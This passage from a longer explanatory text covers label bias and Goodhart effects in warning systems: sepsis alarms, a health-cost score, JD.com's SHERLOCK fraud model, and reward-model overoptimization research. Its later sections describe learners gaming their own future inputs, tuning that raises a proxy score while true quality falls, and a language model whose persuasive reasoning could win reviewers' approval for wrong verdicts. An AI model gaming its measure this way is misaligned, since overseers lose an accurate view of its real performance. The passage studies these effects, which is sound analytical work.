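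Differences between officials can narrow the range. Suppose an office assigns claims at random, and one official checks 5% of hers while a colleague checks 15%. The colleague's extra checks give some idea of what the first official is missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows when such differences are enough to recover a model's true error rate, and finds that an exact answer requires very strong assumptions. The outcomes of claims that neither official would check remain unknown.

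When the Dutch department designed a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. The new model had no learned weights, only a fixed list of warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Officials knew why each claim had come to them. In September 2021 the department decided to try the model on 500 rent-benefit claims. Selective labels can't distort a list that doesn't learn from them, but officials still have to check some claims the list doesn't flag to find out what it misses.

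## Choosing the wrong thing to predict

The Dutch benefits department's model was meant to predict which claims were mistaken, but it learned from officials' decisions, and officials sometimes corrected benefits that families were entitled to. Checking every claim would not have solved this problem, because the outcome recorded for each claim would still have been an official's decision.

Most warning systems make a substitution like this because the target isn't in any database, or gets there too late. Someone with medical training has to read a patient's whole record to judge whether the patient had sepsis that doctors could still have treated. No hospital does that for 10,000 stays a year, so the people who build the alarm use something already on file, such as a discharge code, a bill or an order for antibiotics.

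### The part of the error that data can't remove

As before, *x* stands for the indicators. Let *T* be the target (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and *L* the label. A flexible model with enough data gives a score close to E[*L* | *x*], the average label among cases with the readings *x*. That average has two parts:

E[*L* | *x*] = E[*T* | *x*] + *b*(*x*), where *b*(*x*) = E[*L* − *T* | *x*].

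The first part, E[*T* | *x*], is the risk the operators want to know. The second, *b*(*x*), is the bias of the label. It equals the share of such cases that have the label without the event, minus the share that have the event without the label.

A model fitted to *n* similar cases also has some noise in its estimate. Its expected squared error against the true risk is about

*V*/*n* + *b*(*x*)²,

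where *V* is the variance of the label from case to case. More data reduces the first term and does nothing to the second. Retraining can keep the model up to date with a changing world, but *b* changes only if the way people record the label changes.

The example hospital has 360 real cases of sepsis a year, and its coders record 300 of them. Suppose the 60 missing cases all come from one group, 2,000 older patients whose sepsis begins with confusion instead of fever. This group has 120 cases, a risk of 6%, but staff recognise only half of them. The other 8,000 patients have 240 cases, a risk of 3%, and staff recognise them all. The recorded rate is 3% in both groups, so the system gives the older patients the same average score as everyone else, which is half their true risk.

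The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of a score for the older group.

| Training data from this group | Error from noise | Error from the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stays (about five weeks) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 stays (one year) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 stays (ten years) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A hundred times as much data removes about 7% of the total error. The hospital wouldn't notice how small the improvement is, because it tests each new version against the same discharge codes. On that test, the error falls from 1.2 points to 0.1, so the alarm looks nearly perfect.

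The harm depends on how much *b* varies between groups. If staff missed one case in six in every group, all the scores would be a sixth too low, but the ranking of patients would stay the same and a lower threshold would correct the error. If staff miss half the cases in one group and none in the other, patients in the first group are ranked too low relative to those in the second.

### Health costs in place of health needs

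In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured a bias of this kind in a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

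A programme like this should go to the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can see how the same patient would do both with and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. Sickness is also hard to measure, so the maker of the score used costs as a proxy, training it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling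 anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Based on laboratory results and blood pressure readings, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

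Yet the score predicted its label well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of mistrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help, because the difference was in the label, which was spending.

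### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table covers the 3% of patients that each model scored highest in the one-third of the data that the researchers had kept for testing.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
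| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none was bad at predicting the others' outcomes. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last, yet someone comparing the models only on overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label made little difference.

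The total-cost model in the first row was also, in effect, a retrained version of the maker's score. The maker had fitted the original to a national dataset, and this model was fitted to the hospital's own patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the new model's top group, compared with 17.7% of the original's. The two samples differ, so the drop may mean little, but refitting on fresh local data clearly didn't fix the score while the label stayed the same.

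When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on the company's data, and the two sides were still planning a corrected product for clinics to use.

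The company, Optum, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It argued that the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. Doctors made the final choice at the hospital in the study, but they corrected little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

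The programme was partly meant to save money, which is a better defence of the cost label. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs are a closer match than total costs. The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, and it probably still understates the needs of patients who have trouble getting care, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file.

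New York's departments of health and financial services later wrote jointly to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to warn that the score's effects could be discriminatory, according to *The Optum Healthcare Algorithm Bias Against Black Patients (2019)*.

### Predicting the doctor's suspicion

A label can also be wrong because it records what doctors thought, when the alarm was supposed to recognize the illness before they did. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with fixed weights, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

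An order for antibiotics predicts a recorded diagnosis of sepsis very well, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Suppose doctors order them early for 80% of patients who later get a sepsis label and for 15% of the rest. An alarm that simply went off after each of those orders would have an AUROC of about 0.83, but it would give doctors no new information. If the hospital tested the alarm only on scores from before the order, every patient would have the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

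Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. Later studies elsewhere mostly found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them, with more than 900,000 cases, and estimated an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

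Much of the disagreement with Epic was about the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called its definition of sepsis, "based on billing codes alone", imprecise. A result from another hospital fits this account. Cull and colleagues judged the same model against diagnosis codes in 2023 and found an AUROC of 0.83. The patients were different too, so the label may not explain the whole gap. (Accounts of the original label also differ. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, write that Epic had classified cases by lactic acid values, a blood measurement that rises in severe sepsis.)

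Ostermayer and colleagues evaluated the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. They identified sepsis using Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition that requires signs of failing organs in a patient with a suspected infection. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes.

In the same study, the share of correct alerts depended heavily on what counted as correct. The model raised alerts in 7,183 visits, and 31% of those alerts were correct if sepsis at any point in the stay counted, even before the alert. Only 7.6% were correct if the sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert, which is the figure a hospital needs if it wants a warning.

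Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model recognized sepsis before doctors began treating it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that test the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only scores from before treatment were used. Its modest accuracy seems to have come from patients whom doctors were already treating, which supports the earlier argument that it had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion more than the disease.

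### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version meant to fix these problems. It combines many decision trees, and its developers trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition. Each hospital can refit it to its own past patients before switching it on. Its inputs still include records of the medicines patients receive. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

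*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had refitted the model. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare it with the refitted version 2 on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2 was better at all four.

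The researchers repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. They counted sepsis as recognised at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria). The last two columns use the score threshold that catches 60% of cases at each site.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before recognition | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
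|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so version 2 does more than repeat what doctors have already decided. For the cases it caught, the median warning time before recognition ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Most alerts were still wrong. The required score threshold also varied from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's could miss far more cases than it expected or give its nurses too many alerts to handle.

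These results leave out some of the hardest cases. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live during the study and could have prompted some of the orders that count towards the definition. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates didn't change when version 2 replaced version 1.

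Sepsis-3, as hospitals compute it from their records, still depends on what doctors do. It counts an infection as suspected only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspects sepsis in one of the example hospital's confused older patients, the label marks that patient as not having it, and an alert counts as false. Testing the scores before recognition doesn't change this, because it shows only that the model can predict a doctor's suspicion hours in advance. That is useful when the suspicion is right, but the test doesn't measure how well the model detects sepsis in patients whom no doctor suspected.

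### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They had refitted it on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays, using Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, it scored patients in 198,494 visits and stays. Nobody was shown the scores, so they couldn't affect the outcomes. The team judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

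| Definition | Main use | Share of cases with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting the quality of hospital care to the US government | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Counting cases for public health | 2.0% | 0.85 |

None of these is the single correct label. Sepsis-3 picks up more infections than the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a sustained course of antibiotics, but it also includes more false ones. SEP-1 combines older criteria, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate, with failing organs. Hospitals might reasonably choose different labels depending on whether they want to improve their official ratings, count cases or treat patients earlier, and they would get different alarms if they retrained on those labels.

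The definition with the highest AUROC isn't necessarily the best either. SEP-1 had the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 had the highest share of correct alerts, partly because it counts more than twice as many cases. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, 11% of alerts were correct and the median warning time was 3.4 hours.

Dutta and colleagues also checked the scores from before doctors acted. For Sepsis-3, they found no loss of accuracy before the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that test when they begin to worry, so some of the model's accuracy may still come from their concern. However, precision also rose, which suggests that this check covered a different, sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank. In the study of four health systems, measuring before the lactate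 order made little difference.

A definition also needs a time limit, because "sepsis at some point in this stay" and "sepsis in the next eight hours" are different targets. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly result is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears, since the per-stay result describes how well the model sorts stays after the fact.

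### Why retraining can't take all the credit

Version 2 came from retraining in the broad sense, and it is clearly better than version 1. But Epic changed several things at once. It replaced the label with a clinical definition, revised the inputs, switched from logistic regression to decision trees, and let hospitals fit the model to their own patients. None of these studies isolated the effect of any one change.

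The study of four health systems can't isolate the effect of local fitting, because every site had done it. Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without local fitting and still got an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, well within the range of the refitted models, so local fitting can't explain all of the improvement over version 1. It may still matter for hour-by-hour warnings, where the AUROC was only 0.62 for the unfitted model and 0.84 for Dutta and colleagues' refitted one. That comparison is weak, because Tuttle and colleagues used a harder test, comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay.

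The comparison also favours version 2 because the researchers judged both versions against Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was trained to predict. This probably explains only part of the difference, since Dutta and colleagues' model had an even higher AUROC against SEP-1, which it wasn't trained on.

The formula for *b* suggests that if Epic had instead kept billing codes as the label and antibiotic orders as an input, and refitted version 1 every month, the model would have become better at predicting billing codes. It would also have kept its weight on antibiotic orders for as long as those orders predicted the codes.

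TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's reply that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concern first-generation models. That is a fair reason not to judge version 2 by version 1's results, but version 2's results shouldn't reassure the organisations that still use version 1.

### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is sometimes a better choice than the true outcome because it can be cheap enough to make up for its bias. Doctors at the example hospital would have to review a random sample of about 900 records to estimate the overall rate of sepsis more accurately than the discharge codes do. The codes are biased by 0.6 percentage points, but they cover all 10,000 stays and cost nothing extra.

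For the confused older patients, whose codes are wrong by 3 points, reviewing about 60 records would be enough to get a more accurate estimate than the codes give. A hospital with little time for reviews should therefore focus on the groups whose labels it has most reason to distrust.

A proxy can also be more useful than the true outcome because it is available sooner. In the earlier example of a monthly rate that drifts by 0.1 points a month, the smallest achievable squared error was 0.26 with immediate labels and 0.89 with labels six months late. An immediate proxy with the same noise does better than the late labels if its squared bias is less than the difference, 0.63, which allows a bias of up to about 0.8 points. The faster the world changes, the more bias is worth accepting to get labels sooner. For a ten-year heart-risk score, an early proxy may be the only way to learn about recent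 patients.

Whether the bias is tolerable depends on what the score is for. A hospital can accept a label that understates every risk if it only ranks patients and a higher true risk always means a higher expected label, but not if it also needs the absolute risk. In both cases, the operators need to compare the label with something closer to the target, at least in a sample. They need to do this separately for groups that differ in how often they see a doctor or how readily staff recognise their illness, because a check on the average patient would have missed the bias in Obermeyer and colleagues' cost score.

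The label should also not depend on the response that the alert is meant to speed up. If that dependence is unavoidable, as with most computable definitions of sepsis, operators can at least remove inputs that reveal the response and test the scores produced before the response began.

Finally, the bias has to stay about the same once the alarm is in use, and it may not when staff write the labels themselves. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But they identified sepsis by billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues point out that staff who are more alert to sepsis may also find and record milder cases. If a hospital codes 300 patients a year as having sepsis and 60 of them die, the recorded death rate is 20%. If staff also code 100 mild cases a year after the launch, and two of those patients die,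 the rate falls to 15.5% without the alarm saving anyone.

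## What repeated tuning does to an imperfect target

A proxy that is good enough when a system goes live can get worse because the operators tune the system to it. Economists met this problem with an early sign of inflation. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reports that in 1970 Charles Goodhart and a colleague investigated whether the amount of money in the British economy was a leading indicator of output and prices, and at first the relation looked quite stable. Central banks then began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes best so far.

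By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this. But the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked, half joking, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

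The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under the old policy, but people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation to create jobs, people would come to expect the inflation, and the old relation would no longer hold. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this critique but is broader, because the authorities change their behaviour too. Once they set a target, they want to show that they met it, and they may overlook signs that somebody is manipulating the figures.

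### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The examples here apply them to warning systems.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high measurement also selects for error in the measurement. If a hospital tests many versions of its alarm and keeps the one with the highest sensitivity, the winner is probably luckier than average as well as better.
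- **Extremal:** selection leads to a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary sepsis alarms, a higher AUROC may well go with earlier warnings. But the alarm with the highest AUROC of all may be one that reacts to orders for antibiotics and gives no warning.
- **Causal:** the operator changes the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose fewer patients die on wards where nurses open alerts quickly, because those wards have more nurses. If the hospital makes each alert block the screen until somebody opens it, opening times will fall on every ward, but deaths won't.
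- **Adversarial:** people with other goals act on the measure. The borrowers and malware authors discussed earlier do this, but so can staff. Investigators who get a bonus for every alert they confirm have a reason to confirm doubtful ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four effects to beat. These views are compatible because no one can keep luck from helping the winner of a noisy test, but an analyst can estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck and subtract it.

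### How much of a gain is luck

Let *X* be the true quality of a version and *Z* the noise in the test, with an average of zero and no connection to *X*. The hospital sees only *M* = *X* + *Z*. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the true quality after a test result *m* is

E[*X* | *M* = *m*] = *μ* + (*m* − *μ*) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

where *μ* is the average quality of all versions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general form. The fraction is the slope of a regression of *X* on *M*, which is their covariance divided by the variance of *M*. The covariance is just Var(*X*), because the noise is independent of the quality.

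When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of any apparent gain is real. The example hospital measures sensitivity on 300 cases of sepsis a year, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the true sensitivities of its candidate versions have a standard deviation of the same size, a version that tests 8 points above average is probably 4 points above average.

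If the versions are all equally good, none of the gain is real, and the winner's lead depends only on how many versions the hospital tries.

| Versions tested | Winner's average lead from chance alone | On the hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 4 points |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard errors | 9 points |

The best of 100 alarms that each catch 60% of cases will therefore seem to catch about 67%. The AEGIS trial rejected any version below 65%. An alarm that really catches 60% has about a 4% chance of reaching 65% by luck, but with 100 tries at least one is almost certain to reach it. Software that searches for good configurations can easily make 100 tries, and monthly retraining makes as many in a little over eight years.

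These figures assume that the chance errors in the versions' scores are independent. If the hospital tests every version on the same 300 patients, the versions will mostly catch and miss the same people, so they will share much of that error, and the shared part doesn't help any of them win. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the lead from chance halves. Testing the winner again on new patients removes the false gain, on average.

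Some of the breakdown that Goodhart saw may have been of this sort. A bank that picks the measure with the best record picks a lucky one, and that record would probably have worsened even if the bank had never tried to control the measure.

Choosing the version with the best test score is still worthwhile when the versions differ in true quality. If the variance in true quality equals the variance of the test error, the best of 100 versions scores about 3.5 standard errors above average, and about 1.8 of those standard errors reflect better true quality.

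*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, however, that normal noise produces only a weak form of the law. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the relation can reverse, so that among the top measurements, higher ones go with lower true values. Suppose one stay in a thousand at the example hospital has a laboratory result with a misplaced decimal point, and the alarm gives all of these stays a score near the maximum. The ten highest scores of the year will then mostly come from typing errors, in patients whose risk is only about 3%. Raising the threshold would remove real cases before it removed the errors.

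### Keeping alerts at 5% of patients

Measures of an alarm's daily operation can become targets too. Suppose the example hospital decides that nurses can handle alerts for 5% of patients, and its software retunes the threshold to keep alerts at that share. Suppose sepsis later becomes twice as common. The table assumes that the alarm still separates septic patients from others as well as before.

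| | Normal year | Sepsis doubles, alerts kept at 5% | Sepsis doubles, threshold unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of sepsis | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Alerts | 500 | 500 | 640 |
| Correct alerts | 151 | 264 | 302 |
| Missed cases | 149 | 336 | 298 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 53% | 47% |

With the fixed share, nurses get as many alerts as before and more of them are right, but the number of missed cases has more than doubled. A manager who saw only the number of alerts and how many were right would think the alarm had improved. If every patient's risk doubled, the ranking would stay the same and the same patients would set off alerts.

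Alerting on a fixed share of patients also hides changes that a rising number of alerts would reveal. In the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% around the time of the first COVID-19 cases. A rule that kept the share at 9% would have hidden this rise, but it would also have spared the nurses in Michigan the flood of alerts that led their hospital to switch the alarm off. A hospital can limit alerts and still detect such changes if it alerts nurses only to the 5% of patients with the highest scores and separately counts how many patients exceed a fixed threshold.

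### Tuning to what staff accept

The acceptance rate is an attractive tuning target because an alarm that staff ignore is useless, and because operators can count accepted alerts within hours, long before any diagnosis code arrives. But staff accept an alert most readily when they already believe it.

Suppose 100 of the alarm's alerts concern patients whom doctors are already treating for suspected sepsis, and staff accept 90 of them. Another 100 concern patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Twenty of these patients have it, and staff accept 10 of the alerts. The overall acceptance rate is 50%. If the hospital retunes the alarm to give only the first 100 alerts, the rate rises to 90%, but staff learn nothing new from the alerts, and the 10 patients who would have been treated earlier no longer are. Counting only accepted alerts that came before the first order for antibiotics or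 a culture would remove much of the credit for alerts about patients already being treated.

The Chinese online retailer JD.com retrains a fraud system on a measure of this kind. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that examines suspicious cases, lists the risk factors it finds and judges each case malicious or benign. Fraud experts review the results and correct the errors. The software tracks the share of results they accept over the latest seven days, and starts a new round of training if that share falls by 5% from the level where it settled after the last update.

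The paper never defines this "Expert Acceptance Rate". It is presumably the share of the system's analyses that reviewers accept, but accepting an analysis could mean agreeing with the verdict, the listed risk factors or both. In any of these cases, the rate doesn't measure how much fraud the company stops. If experts review all 4,600 of the system's daily cases, random variation moves the weekly rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a fall from 82% to 78% would be a real change in acceptance rather than chance.

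In a live test, JD.com sent 80% of cases to SHERLOCK and the rest to its older system of rules and conventional models. Experts accepted 82% of SHERLOCK's results and 31% of the older system's, and their average review took three minutes instead of fifteen. But the older system gave slightly better verdicts on a separate set of 1,000 cases that experts had judged in detail. It wrongly flagged 4% of benign cases and caught 82% of malicious ones, while the better of two SHERLOCK models wrongly flagged 10% and caught 84%.

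The two tests used different cases, but the verdicts were so similar in quality that they can't easily explain a 51-point difference in acceptance. The explanations are a more likely cause. The older system filled in templates, while SHERLOCK wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning saves experts a lot of work, but a convincing explanation could also persuade a hurried reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

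The training probably adds to that risk. A language model turns corrections into training examples by inventing reasoning that could have led to the expert's lists of accepted and rejected risk factors. Its instructions require a monologue that sounds like a genuine expert.

Over 90 days of use, the rate at which experts accepted the model's verdicts fell twice. The software retrained the model each time, and the rate recovered, first to 86% and then to 87%. Lu and colleagues attribute the falls to new fraud tactics. They had no comparison group still using the old version, and staff could add new facts to the system's knowledge base at any time, so they can't show how much of the recovery came from retraining. The 90-day evaluation also didn't report fraud losses or any other outcome. If a new scheme fools both the model and the experts, the experts will accept a verdict of "benign", the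 acceptance rate will stay high and no retraining will start.

### Rewarding versions that make the future easier to predict

A system can also become more accurate by changing what it has to predict. A news site might judge its recommender by how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can then score higher by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this kind of change, in which an algorithm's own behaviour alters the data it later receives.

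Ordinary training mostly misses this opportunity because it corrects each prediction against the current outcome. Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding an outer tuning loop. They used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. The software regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

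In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other was exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only points from the current round, so it should never have cooperated.

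The standard learners almost never accepted worse results now to get better ones later, but they often did when the outer loop was added, especially in large populations. The loop compared learners after their earlier choices had taken effect, so it kept the ones that had made their own later rounds easier.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the site less. The outer loop made the recommender's accuracy improve faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders with the loop caused more change than those without it only when they were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, they caused less.

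As a remedy, the researchers regularly moved each learner between copies of its environment, so that another learner benefited from its earlier choices. This worked in the two simple tests, except that some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender.

Ordinary monthly retraining carries much less of this risk. The example hospital fits each version to past stays and doesn't choose versions by what happens after their release. A hospital group would face the problem if it ran 20 versions in 20 hospitals and, every quarter, replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a version whose alerts prompt cultures and antibiotics helps to create labels that match its alerts. A version whose alerts lead doctors to prevent sepsis seems inaccurate, so the group would tend to discard it. In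 the terms of performative prediction, plain refitting moves towards a stable model, while this quarterly selection pushes towards an optimal one, which has the lowest prediction error but doesn't necessarily lead to the healthiest patients.

Moving versions between these hospitals would help only with slow effects, such as coders learning to record sepsis for flagged patients. It wouldn't help with antibiotic orders, because they change the label within the same stay.

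Leaving out the outer loop doesn't fully prevent the problem either. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. Without an outer loop, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative rounds followed another cooperative round, which raised their reward. Its estimate for the current move therefore wrongly included the benefit of the previous one. A hospital that compares thresholds by each month's results could make the same mistake, because a ward with a low threshold this month probably had one last month too.

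### How far tuning can go before it does harm

To measure when tuning starts to do harm, researchers need the true score as well as the proxy, but the true score is rarely available for warning systems. Gao and colleagues created an artificial one for language models. Developers often tune these models with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then tuned answers to score well on the smaller models.

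The simplest tuning method generates *n* answers and picks the one that the small model rates highest. The gold score then followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, *α* is the initial rate of gain, and *β* is how quickly the gain wears off. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, while the small model's own score keeps rising. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, choosing from 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, choosing from 150 raises it by the maximum of 1.00, and choosing from 20,000 raises it by only 0.76.

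Gao and colleagues proposed this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Tuning by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the last *d*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

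Regressional error alone can't produce such a peak, because by the earlier formula the expected true value always rises with the measured one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, because tuning leads to answers unlike those the small model learned from. They also calculated the effect of refitting the small model on fresh judgements during tuning. With *k* equal rounds of reinforcement learning, the gold score would rise by *βd* ln *k*, but the regressional loss would remain. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round.

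*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It confirmed that the gain at first grows in proportion to *d*, but found that the peak gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by about 40%. The evidence against faster growth, such as growth with the square root of the number of comparisons, is strong, but for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

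Aouad and colleagues compare the task to picking the largest of many random numbers from noisy information, which is close to a hospital picking the best of 100 versions. The comparison with warning systems is weaker for a plain monthly refit, which matches scores to labels and doesn't search for outputs that a flawed judge will rate highly. Neither experiment used human judgements as labels, so neither measured the gap between a label and the real target.

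SHERLOCK is a much closer match. It is trained partly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the preferred answers are those that experts approved. Its acceptance rate could therefore keep rising even after its verdicts start to get worse. JD.com could check for this by comparing the acceptance rate with confirmed fraud after each update.

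## Statistical tests for drift

JD.com's software starts a new round of training when the experts' acceptance rate falls by 5%. This rule is a simple drift detector, because it compares new data with older data and signals when they differ by too much. Statisticians have designed detectors that also allow for chance variation. Some compare indicators or scores, which are available the same day, while others track the system's errors and must wait for labels.

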